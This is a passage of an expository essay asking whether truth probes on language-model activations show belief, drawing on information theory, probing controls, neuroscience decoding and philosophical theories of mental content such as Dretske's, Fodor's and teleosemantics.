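# Why decodable information falls short of belief: misrepresentation, use and coherence

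## What does it mean to decode a proposition from a language model, and what would believing it take?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text will continue. While processing a sentence, it computes many intermediate numbers, and for about a decade researchers have trained small, separate classifiers to predict properties of the sentence from those numbers alone. Early classifiers mostly predicted grammatical properties. Some more recent ones predict whether a sentence is true, and they often do well on sentences that were not in their training data. Whether the model therefore believes the true sentences depends partly on what a classifier's success establishes and partly on what a belief is. Machine-learning researchers have mostly worked on the first question and philosophers on the second, and neuroscientists have faced much the same problem with brain scans.

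### From text to activations

The model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the numbers for "Orleans" reflect the "New" in front of it. A small neural network then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", after which a good model puts high probability on "Louisiana" and very little on "banana". To produce longer text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the prompt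 and runs the whole computation again.

Developers set the model's weights, its fixed internal settings, through training. They feed it the opening of a passage, compare its prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable. A later phase adjusts the weights toward answers that human raters prefer. No step sets aside a place for recording whether a sentence is true, so if a model contains such a record, it is a by-product of training. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this a real possibility because tracking the truth is useful in so many contexts.

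An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides the model at a chosen layer. The upstream system, below that layer, turns a sentence s into an activation h(s), and the downstream system, above it, turns h(s) into an output. A probe is a classifier that a researcher applies to h(s), and the model does not use it to produce the output.

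To train a truth probe, a researcher labels sentences true or false, runs them through the model and saves one activation per sentence, often the one at the last token. The probe receives only these activations, not the text. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, so that every sentence could be plotted as a point on a graph. "Paris is in France" might land at (2.0, 1.5), near other true sentences, and "Paris is in Japan" at (0.5, −0.5), near other false ones. Training a linear probe means finding a line that separates the two groups, such as x + y = 1.5. The probe's score for a sentence is then x + y − 1.5, which is 2.0 for France and −1.5 for Japan. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities of "true", about 0.88 and 0.18. A truth direction is an arrow at right angles to the line, pointing toward the true sentences. With thousands of numbers per activation, the line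 becomes a flat surface, but the arithmetic is the same. Herrmann and Levinstein, who use a similar two-dimensional sketch, warn that the arrow might mark some other property that differs between the two groups.

The researcher then tests the probe on sentences that were not used in training. Harding counts a probe as successful when its average loss on these sentences falls below some threshold. The loss is higher when the probe gives the correct label a lower probability. A property is decodable when some probe predicts it better than chance.

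### A definition of belief built on probes

This suggests defining a model as believing a proposition p when a successful probe outputs "true" from the model's activations on a sentence that expresses p.

Few authors say outright that a model believes whatever can be decoded from it, and Herrmann and Levinstein reject that view. But they describe probes for belief as "meant to output the LLM's beliefs", and they compare probing to working out from a brain scan whether a person accepts a claim. Probing is appealing because researchers can inspect every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a person. An economist can find out what a person believes by paying her for accurate forecasts, but this doesn't work on a language model. Probing also has practical motives. If a model recommends a job candidate and gives its reasons, an employer would like to know whether those reasons affected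 the recommendation. A lie detector for models also needs some independent way to read what the model takes to be true.

Existing detectors do not yet provide a reliable measure of what a model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many of eight published probes fail when a model plays a persona with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors, two of them probes, and concluded that they cannot support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs.

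The definition needs to be conditional. People go on believing things they are not thinking about, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) notes that only a few of an adult's beliefs can be at the fore of the mind at any one time. An activation, however, exists only while the model processes a text. So under the revised definition, the model believes p if a successful probe would output "true" were the model given p. This change is fairly harmless, but the definition has more serious problems.

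### How much information a probe finds

Probing has a clean interpretation in information theory. Write Z for the label of a randomly chosen sentence and h for its activation. The entropy H(Z) is the average uncertainty about the label, measured in bits; if half the sentences are true and half false, it is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Z|h) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once one knows the activation. The mutual information is the difference:

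I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

Nobody can calculate H(Z|h) directly, since that would take the true probability of each label given each activation, but a probe's cross-entropy loss gives an upper bound on it. This loss is the average, over sentences, of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A probe that gave the correct label 81 per cent every time would have a loss of about 0.3 bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) splits the loss into H(Z|h) and a term for how far the probe's probabilities stray from the true ones. The second term is never negative, so the loss is at least H(Z|h), and subtracting it from H(Z) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. With 1 bit of label entropy and a loss of 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about truth. In practice the bound is an estimate, because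 researchers measure the loss on a finite sample. A better probe tightens the bound, but a failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because a different one might succeed.

Such figures can look more impressive than they are. Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. For English, the labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits and the probe's loss was 0.23 bits, so the activations held at least 3.38 bits of information about the labels, nearly all there was. They then tested fastText, a fixed table with one vector per word regardless of context. Its loss was 0.39 bits, only 0.16 more than BERT's, so most of the 3.38 bits came from knowing which word was there. In six of the eleven languages tested, BERT's estimated advantage was zero or slightly negative.

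Harding adopts the information-theoretic reading, on which activations bear information about a property if and only if a successful probe for it exists. She adds that mutual information belongs to the whole collection of activations. A single activation is a constant, and the mutual information between a constant and anything else is zero, so we can ask what one activation conveys only after fixing a way of decoding it. The proposed definition of belief concerns one proposition at a time, and the 0.7 bits support it less than they seem to, because two probes with the same loss can classify p in opposite ways.

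### Why the text already has it

A more awkward result is the data-processing inequality. If one computes h from s, then h cannot hold more information about a variable than s does:

I(Z;h) ≤ I(Z;s)

A model computes its activations from the text, using weights that stay the same for every sentence, so the activations hold no more information about the text's truth than the text does. In a dataset where every sentence has one settled label, the sentence determines the label, so the text holds the full 1 bit. The string "Paris is in France" holds complete information about its own truth only in the sense that an ideal decoder, equipped with a table of every sentence and its label, would make no mistakes, and all the knowledge of geography would be in the decoder.

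Pimentel and colleagues go further. They assume that no two sentences ever produce the same activations, which is a mild assumption because an exact match between two long lists of numbers is so unlikely. The text could then in principle be recovered from the activations, so the activations hold exactly as much information as the text does. A perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about language but none about the model. The argument applies even if the model is poor, and *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) critical review of the method, reports several studies in which probes recovered significant information from networks with random weights. In this sense, truth can also be decoded from a printed page, though nobody thinks the page has beliefs.

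The obvious reply is that probing is about how easily information can be extracted, not its total amount. Pimentel and colleagues concede this and suggest that researchers work on making "ease of extraction" precise. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), a follow-up on the same problem, does so by defining information relative to a reader who has limited data and may start from wrong assumptions. Processing can add information for such a reader, because it can turn an unmanageable pattern into one that can be learned from a few examples.

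A linear probe trained to separate true sentences from false ones has only one weight for each number in the activation. If it learns from sentences about the locations of some cities and then correctly classifies sentences about others, it can't have learned the new locations from its own training data. The information must come from the language model, which probably learned it in training. The probe's success therefore shows that the model represents the information in a form that a linear probe can use. It doesn't show whether the model's later layers use the activation in the same way.

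### When the probe does the work

All of this depends on the probe being simple. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a way to check. Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, another language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a tag that it kept wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. The model could not have learned these assignments, so a probe that does well on them must be recognising the word from its activation and looking up a tag that the probe itself has memorised. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

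| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These probes score almost the same on the real task. But the large network memorises almost everything on the control task, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy on the real task is poor evidence that ELMo had sorted the words by part of speech. Even the linear probe memorises a fair amount. Hewitt and Liang's general worry is that if an activation preserves its input without loss, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

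Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding the answer. They therefore recommend always using the strongest probe available, and they see little sense in penalising memorisation when so much of knowing a language consists of memorised words. They are right if the aim is to estimate mutual information. But their own theorem shows that mutual information is the same for the model's activations as for the bare text, so estimating it is a poor way to learn about the model. For a claim about belief, the relevant worry is Hewitt and Liang's, that the probe may have learned the task itself.

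Their control does not transfer easily to truth. Belinkov notes that it suits properties of words, but that it is less clear what to do for properties of whole sentences. The control relies on words recurring, so that a probe can memorise a word's random tag and reuse it. Sentences seldom recur, so almost any truth probe would pass. A useful control has to test for the shortcuts that the data allow. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers patch it in elsewhere. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same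 position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where the gap between guessing and perfect prediction is 0.5.

### The same inference in neuroscience

Brain researchers train linear classifiers on scans in much the same way, and many of them have inferred from a classifier's success that the brain region represents whatever the classifier detects. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this inference the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. Their best example is the region V5/MT+, which specialises in motion. Most of its cells respond to the direction of movement, whereas fewer than half do in V1, an earlier visual area. Yet in one brain-imaging study they cite, a classifier identified motion correctly 86 per cent of the time from V1 and only 65 per cent from V5/MT+, so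 a researcher relying on decodability would have picked the wrong region as the one specialised for motion.

Ritchie and colleagues call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because they will use any combination of inputs that separates two conditions, whether or not the brain uses that combination. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which the binary form of a number can be decoded from features of its decimal form. The decoding works because binary and decimal map onto each other systematically, even though a system that works in decimal contains no binary digits.

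Part of the trouble is specific to brain imaging, where each point in a scan averages over a patch of tissue wider than the structures of interest. A researcher who probes a language model has the exact activations, but the classifier can still exploit any information that helps it, whether or not the model uses that information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three models that process both pictures and text, and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. Linear probes on the activations could recover the sphere's material and size, and the number and colours of the background objects, nearly all with close to perfect accuracy, though none of this had any bearing on the answer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks,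 Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit probing with a rich catalogue of the information present in activations, but caution that drawing conclusions from its presence still takes care.

### What believing something involves

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. This is close to the usual definition in philosophy, but it is not very informative without an account of what beliefs do. Three features of belief are standard. First, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, and false otherwise. If a woman believes that the pharmacy shuts at six and it shuts at five, her belief is false, but it is still a belief about when the pharmacy shuts. Second, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science,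 where Mandelbaum and Ballarini's entry appears, people treat the content of a belief as true when they reason about something to which it is relevant. If the woman also believes that it is now half past five, she concludes that she has half an hour. Third, according to the same encyclopedia, believing something typically leads a person to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if the belief were true, so if the woman wants aspirin, she sets off.

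Mutual information measures how two variables vary together, and that relationship can be weak or strong but not true or false. Suppose a probe reads "true" from a model's activation on "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The model may have a false belief that the probe has detected, or it may have no such belief and the probe may be wrong. Mutual information of 0.7 bits is compatible with either explanation.

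The probe scores each sentence separately, and nothing in the method connects one score with another. If the test sentences include no negations, the probe could assign 0.9 to both a sentence and its negation without affecting its measured loss. If a person sincerely accepted both, we would wonder whether she had understood the question.

A probe's success does not show that the model acts on the information the probe decodes. If every layer above the probe were deleted, the model could no longer output a word, but the probe's loss would not change, because the activation depends only on earlier computation. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for a mechanism, beyond a decodable difference, by which the model marks a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and then uses that mark, along with whatever else it has computed, to determine its output. They propose four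 standards for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

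## Can a state that only carries information be wrong?

Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of accuracy makes sense only if an internal state represents something as being so. Probing has already shown that the state carries information, and the simplest explanation of how a physical state comes to represent something uses this fact. Smoke carries information about fire, and a tree stump's rings carry information about the tree's age. According to informational accounts, thoughts are about things in much the same way, once we define "carries information" correctly. The difficulty for these accounts is that a belief can be false, and it is hard to define information so that it can be false too, and harder still to make it false in the right cases.

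### Dretske's definition

The classic informational account is Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). In his own summary of it, Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts from the mathematical theory of communication, the source of the bits that researchers use to score probes. A throw of a fair die generates log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. But the theory mostly deals in averages, as mutual information does, whereas Dretske is after what one particular signal conveys. Nobody can average the news that a grandmother has had a stroke with the news that a daughter is getting married. He therefore proposes that a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

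P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k stands for whatever the receiver already knows. If a chess player knows that her opponent's knight is on one of two squares, she learns where it is by learning that it is not on one of them. A fuel gauge carries the information that the tank contains fuel if this is certain given the reading. The signal must also depend lawfully on the condition. A thermometer that reads 72°F in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if that room also happens to be at 72°F.

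Dretske has three reasons for setting the standard as high as certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a fruit is ripe (0.91) and the information that it is local (0.91) without carrying the information that it is both, because the probability of both can be as low as 0.82. Second, information could be lost in copying. If a copy makes it 0.91 probable that the original is a certain way, and the original makes it 0.91 probable that the world is a certain way, the copy may make it only about 0.83 probable that the world is that way. Third, if you draw a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know that it is red, so it would be odd to say you have the information that it is.

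Dretske calculates the probabilities with a stable background held fixed, including a sound spring in the gauge. This is his reply to the objection that nothing in the real world is certain, since the spring could always break. Similarly, we ignore the air when we call a refrigerator empty.

Information of this kind cannot be false, so philosophers call it factive. If a fuel gauge's reading makes it certain that there is fuel in the tank, then there is fuel in the tank. If the needle has stuck at the halfway mark and the tank is empty, the reading carries no information about the fuel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* similarly distinguishes natural from non-natural meaning. If Colleen's spots mean measles, as smoke means fire, then she has measles, but the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means that she has measles whether or not she does.

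Beliefs, like sentences, can be false, and Dretske accepts this. A woman who wrongly believes that the pharmacy shuts at six cannot have got her belief from the information that it does, because information in his sense has to be true. Dretske also notes another difference between information and belief. All water contains oxygen as a matter of law, so any signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. But a child can believe that there is water in the glass without having any beliefs about oxygen.

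### How the error disappears

If we drop the requirement of certainty and say that a state means whatever reliably causes it, the theory can count mistakes as correct. Suppose that horses reliably cause a state H in someone's brain, so H means "horse". On dark nights, cows sometimes look like horses and cause H too. We would ordinarily say that a person who takes one of these cows for a horse is mistaken. But cows on dark nights are among H's reliable causes, so the theory implies that H means "horse or cow on a dark night". H is then true of the cow, and the person has made no mistake.

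The same reasoning works for any error whose cause recurs, because we can always add the cause to the content. This is the disjunction problem, a disjunction being a claim of the form "A or B". Its best-known statement is in the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin style* (1984). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists things besides lookalikes that can set off a state that we would like to mean "dog", including a dose of LSD, an electrode in the brain, and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?"

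Counting only the causes that operate in good conditions does not settle what H means. It rules out cows, since nobody takes a cow for a horse at noon from ten feet away, but it does not rule out the image on the retina, which causes H in good light just as the horse does. It is also unclear why the meaning H has in good light should carry over to the dark. One could as easily hold that H means "horse" at noon and "horse or cow" at midnight.

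### A period of learning

Dretske's own solution begins with maps. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place, even if the mapmaker was mistaken, because people have given blue ink the job of carrying that information. Dretske thinks that brain states acquire such jobs through learning, without anyone assigning them. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects her until a state of her brain responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. After that, the state means "bird". If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", she has a false belief, because the aeroplane has set off a state that developed to carry information about birds.

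This gives the right verdict about the aeroplane, and it places the source of the error in the state's history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections to it, both from Fodor's 1984 paper. The first is that learning has no clear end, since children and adults keep adjusting how they apply words as they use them. The second is more damaging. If a fox had walked past a child on the last day of her lessons about dogs, it would have set off the state, just as a fox does the day after. So the lessons have taught her a state that responds to dogs or foxes, and the later response to a fox is not a mistake. We could reply that the teacher meant her to learn "dog", but then the state's content depends on the teacher's thoughts, and the theory was meant to explain how thoughts get their content.

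Dretske's treatment of the oxygen also creates a tension. He says that the child has learned "water" and not "contains oxygen" because, when tested with rust or air, she doesn't call them water. That seems right, but he is using her responses to new samples as evidence of what she learned, and she calls a distant aeroplane a "bird". By the same standard, she has learned something like "bird or distant aeroplane". He does allow that a beginner's concept may only approximate the adult one, but that makes her early mistakes harder to identify as mistakes.

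### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor developed his own solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content* (1990). The idea is that cows on dark nights cause H only because horses do. If horses stopped causing H, so that the state no longer had anything to do with horses, a horse-like cow would not cause it either. The reverse does not hold, since people could learn to tell the animals apart in the dark and go on recognising horses. The mistaken connection therefore depends on the correct one, and the correct one doesn't depend on it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a state means X if

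- it is a law that Xs cause the state;
- whenever other things cause it, their doing so depends on Xs causing it, and not the other way round;
- this dependence holds at a single time, and is not merely a matter of which connection came first.

The clause about time is meant to rule out cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell makes a dog salivate only because food made it salivate earlier, but salivating is not a thought about food.

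This proposal handles the cow case elegantly. It also handles the question about Fido, because the question prompts a thought of a dog only in someone who already connects the state with dogs. Unlike the appeal to a learning period, it doesn't require a teacher or a point at which learning ends. But an electrode could presumably trigger almost any brain state directly, whether or not dogs can, and then the condition on other causes almost never holds. Indistinguishable substances are also a problem. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that people once took for a single substance, jade. Before chemists could separate them, anything that broke the link between the state and one mineral would also have broken its link to the other. Each link depends on the other, so on this proposal the state means neither. In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, an online discussion among philosophers,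 Frances Egan makes a similar but more general complaint, that whatever relation a state bears to cows, it also bears to stages in the lives of cows.

The deepest objection is that the natural explanation of the dependence assumes the meaning that the dependence was supposed to produce. If we ask why a fox can trigger a pattern of nerve cells only because a dog can, the natural answer is that the pattern means "dog" and foxes look like dogs.

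### Settling for probability

Dretske's account requires a signal to make p certain, so a state can carry the information that p only if p is true. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's summary, called the demand for certainty a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan. If a state only has to make p more probable, it can carry the information that p when p is false. For example, smoke raises the probability of fire even when it comes from a smoke machine. Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018), in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, think it obvious that misrepresentation is possible if a belief's content is whatever it is positively correlated with.

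A state is correlated with many things it does not represent. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, as well as about the streets. Mutual information is also symmetric, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire, although nobody thinks that fire represents smoke. Yetman therefore makes carrying information only one of four conditions on representation, and the others concern how the system uses the information.

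Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, tries to manage with statistics alone. A concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, which need not include the thing that caused it this time. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, set the proposal out as two comparisons. A state R represents S if

P(R | S) > P(R | S′) for every rival thing S′, and

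P(S | R) > P(S | R′) for every rival state R′

Suppose a brain has two states, DOG and MAMMAL. Dogs set off DOG more reliably than wolves or fat cats do, and a dog is more likely to be present when DOG is active than when MAMMAL is. So DOG represents dogs, and it is in error when a wolf sets it off. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder’s SINBAD Neurosemantics*, regards such errors as a normal result of sorting things with a noisy brain.

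The account even allows a state to be wrong most of the times it is active. Suppose a predator is near an animal 1 per cent of the time, and the animal's alarm state is active on 95 per cent of those occasions and on 10 per cent of the rest. Fewer than one alarm in ten is then correct. But danger sets the state off far more reliably than safety does, so it still represents danger.

The disjunction "horse or cow on a dark night" has a lower figure than "horse", because if horses set off H 90 per cent of the time and cows on dark nights do so 30 per cent of the time, the figure for the combined class must fall in between. But the figure for "horse in good light" may be 99 per cent. H would then mean "horse in good light", and applying it to a horse at dusk would be a mistake. The account therefore needs to restrict which classes count as rivals. Robert Rupert's similar theory, which the Stanford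 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, considers only natural kinds, such as species and chemicals. That restriction does not work for a concept like "football", or for truth.

Artiga and Sebastián offer a different case. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and some predators avoid both. Suppose each insect sets off the predator's warning state 60 per cent of the time. Bees are then no more likely than droneflies to set it off, so on this comparison the state does not represent bees. If bees evolved to look less like themselves, to escape predators that had learned to attack anything of that appearance, droneflies would be more likely to set off the state, and it would represent droneflies. That would leave unexplained why the predator refuses a harmless meal. Artiga and Sebastián also object that content would depend on how common each insect is, so that killing bees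 could change what a frog represents. That objection does not apply to this comparison, because each insect sets off the state 60 per cent of the time however many bees there are. But the predator's refusal still needs explaining, which suggests that what the predator does with the state matters to what the state represents.

In *Signals* (2010), Brian Skyrms treats a signal's content as all the changes it makes to the probabilities of the possible situations, rather than choosing a single object. The nervous animal's alarm raises the probability of a predator from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. When there is no predator, the alarm has raised the probability of something false, and Skyrms can call this misinformation. This is a good account of how signals mislead, but it doesn't provide the single claim that the animal would have to get wrong for it to have a false belief.

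### A probe for truth

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that probing gives compelling evidence that language models meet the informational condition on representation. Their main example is a model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein note that on a non-factive notion of information, representation can be closely tied to information and still allow error. Their case for representation also relies on testing models against other conditions.

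The disjunction problem is worse for truth than for Othello, because a model learns from what people write and some falsehoods are popular. The counts below are invented, for a state that is active when a model reads certain sentences. "Widely asserted" means that the sentence, or an equivalent one, is common in the model's training text.

| Kind of sentence | Number tested | State active | Errors if it means "true" | Errors if it means "widely asserted" |
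|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, widely asserted | 480 | 480 | 0 | 0 |
| False, widely asserted | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| False, seldom asserted | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True, seldom asserted | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If a researcher labels the 1,000 sentences outside the bottom row true or false, the state matches the labels 98 per cent of the time and carries about 0.88 of a possible 1 bit of information about truth. If the state represents truth, its 20 mismatches are mistaken beliefs of the sort that many people share, perhaps including the belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. But the state matches "widely asserted" for all 1,000 sentences. If it represents that instead, it has made no mistakes, and its activity on the Great Wall sentence correctly marks a popular claim.

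Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1. If we take the counts as the real probabilities, the active state doesn't carry the information that a sentence is true, even when the sentence is true, because the probability of truth given that state is only 480/500, or 0.96. The state does carry the information that the sentence is widely asserted. A rule that picked the strongest correlate would also select wide assertion, and it would generally turn errors into successes by finding a property that fits them.

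The bottom row adds 20 true sentences about matters that few people write about. If the state means "true", it still makes 20 errors, and if it means "widely asserted", it now makes 20 as well. On either reading, it is active on 500 sentences that have the property and 20 that lack it, and inactive on 500 that lack it, so any measure of correlation must give the same result for both. The reading with no errors is "true or widely asserted", which is Fodor's disjunction again. Usher's comparison of rival things doesn't help, because truths and widely asserted sentences both always set off the state, which leaves a tie like the one between bees and droneflies.

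Real counts would rarely be so even, and researchers can choose sentences that separate truth from the properties that usually accompany it. This helps show which properties the state tracks. It cannot show that a mismatch with truth is an error, because for every mismatch there is some other property that the state tracks accurately.

The model's training included no period in which only truths triggered the state, and so no such period can set a standard for judging later responses as errors. The model formed the state from text that contained popular falsehoods throughout. The researcher who labels the sentences comes later, and her labels train the probe, not the model. They make the probe's output mean "true" by convention, as blue ink means water on a map. Whether the model's training nevertheless gave the state a function, so that some responses count as failures, is a question for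 teleosemantic accounts.

Fodor's test is whether popular falsehoods activate the state only because truths do. Steering complicates this test, since a researcher can switch the state on by adding a vector to the activations, much as a surgeon could with an electrode. Setting that aside, if a copy of the model were trained on text in which people mostly assert falsehoods, the corresponding state in the copy would probably follow what people assert. This suggests that the original state responded to truths only because people assert them, and therefore means "widely asserted".

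A child who grew up among people with mostly false opinions would come to believe what they said, and we would call her beliefs false rather than conclude that they are only about what people say. She learns some facts through what other people say, just as she detects horses through images on her retina, and Fodor's conditions have difficulty excluding the image from the content of H. A model that learns only from text has no route to the facts except assertion. If dependence on an intermediate step does not change the subject of the child's beliefs, it cannot by itself show that the model's state is about assertion rather than truth.

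## Can training or selection settle what a state is supposed to indicate?

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because they made noise, so pumping is the heart's function. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but is failing at it. Teleosemantic accounts explain the content of mental states in the same way. If a brain has a certain state because past instances of that state carried information about flies, then the state's function is to carry that information, and it misrepresents when it occurs without a fly.

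On this account, if the brain has H because H tracked horses, a cow that sets it off on a dark night causes an error, even if cows do so quite reliably. A state can even be wrong most of the times it occurs. Ruth Millikan, whose *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) helped found this approach, uses the example of sperm, very few of which ever fulfill their function of fertilizing an egg. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) makes a similar point about prey animals, which often react to predators that aren't there because a false alarm does them much less harm than a missed predator.

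### The frog and the fly

A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that move past it. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all of these things were flies, but a frog will also snap at a lead pellet. Suppose a state F in the frog's brain triggers the snap. We would like to say F means "fly" and the frog was wrong about the pellet. But whenever F helped one of the frog's ancestors by indicating a fly, it also indicated a small dark moving thing. The history of selection seems to fit both contents equally well, and if F means "small dark moving thing", the frog has made no mistake. This indeterminacy objection revives the disjunction problem for past causes.

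Millikan's answer depends on the parts of the frog that use F, such as the tongue and the gut. Their job is to feed the frog, and in the past they succeeded only when something edible was in front of it. F therefore means roughly "food here", and a frog that swallows a pellet has misrepresented it as food. One difficulty is that a successful meal also required other things, such as the absence of a snake. A defender can say that snakes were absent most of the time whether or not F occurred, whereas food usually came with F. This seems reasonable, though it leaves the content a little vague.

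Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state. In Goldstein and Levinstein's summary of her toad example, toads that responded to small, dark, moving objects caught more flies, so selection favoured a visual system that responds to these features, and the toad's state represents something small, dark and moving. On this view, a toad that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. An error would require a fault in the visual system, such as a damaged cell that sets off the state when nothing is there. Neander's account fits what a toad's eyes can detect, but it gives up the claim that made the case interesting, that the toad misrepresents the pellet.

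Dretske developed a third view in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Imagine a rat with a brain state that occurs when a tone sounds. The rat gets food if it presses a bar during the tone. The food strengthens the connection between the state and pressing because the state indicates the tone. Dretske calls this recruitment, and he holds that it gives the state the function of indicating the tone. If a similar noise later sets off the state, the rat misrepresents its situation.

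Dretske's later account improves on his earlier appeal to a learning period, because it can answer Fodor's objection about the fox. On the later account, we ask why the connection between the child's "dog" state and the word grew stronger. It grew stronger because she got approval when there was a dog, and calling a fox a dog would not have earned any. The frog's snap is inborn, so learning did not recruit F, and Dretske does not count such states as beliefs. The rat's state remains indeterminate, because it could mean "tone" or "chance of food".

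The most flexible of these accounts is Nicholas Shea's varitel semantics, from *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Shea starts with what a system reliably achieves and looks for a process that stabilised its tendency to achieve it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, lists three such processes: natural selection, a behaviour's contribution to the individual's survival, and learning from feedback. Shea then asks which relations between the system's states and the world explain the achievement. These can be correlations or structural matches like the one between a map and a city. F's correlation with small dark things explains how frogs got fed only because those things were flies. F's content is therefore either flies or nutritious objects, and the frog fails when it catches a pellet.

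Varitel semantics does not settle whether the frog's state means "fly" or "nutritious object", and perhaps nothing does. A frog never needs to tell them apart, so the problem may only be that English has no word for exactly what the state means. This is a good reply for frogs, but it does not help with a state that could mean either "true" or "widely asserted", because popular falsehoods are widely asserted but not true.

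Yetman objects to the link between representation and success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto upside down and follows only half of its instructions to turn right will reliably get lost, but he still has a map. However, the map gets its content from the people who made it, so the example doesn't show that a brain state could mean something if it had never helped the animal do anything.

### What text prediction selects for

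Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a language model's training is a kind of selection. Arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error tend to last, much as useful traits do in animals. Mutations are random, whereas training moves the weights toward lower error. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this difference irrelevant, and it does seem to be, since a trait's function depends on why it persisted, not on how it first arose.

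The obvious objection is that training rewards the wrong thing. In pre-training, a model learns only to predict text, so the loss depends on which word came next and not on whether the resulting sentence is true. Williams notes that if the likeliest continuation is false, its falsity makes no difference to this training. On this view, the function of the model's states is to help it predict words, and none of them has the function of tracking the truth. Goldstein and Levinstein connect this argument with Bender and colleagues' 2021 description of language models as "stochastic parrots".

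Herrmann and Levinstein reply that evolution did not aim at truth either. Natural selection favours true beliefs only when they help animals leave more descendants. Human brains still keep track of cliffs and food, because doing so helps. If the argument from the training objective worked, it would also show that people have no states whose job is to track the truth. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a model will predict a physics textbook better if it has some grasp of physics. Williams imagines a model that first works out the real capital of a country, then predicts a different answer when the passage seems to be written by someone bad at geography.

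These replies show that tracking the truth could be useful for prediction, but how useful it is depends on the text. Suppose a corpus consists of answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the true answer "yes", and each question comes up many times. Five per cent of the answers are false. A model that can only guess has a loss of 1 bit per answer. A model that knows the truth, but nothing about the speakers, does best by giving the true answer a probability of 0.95:

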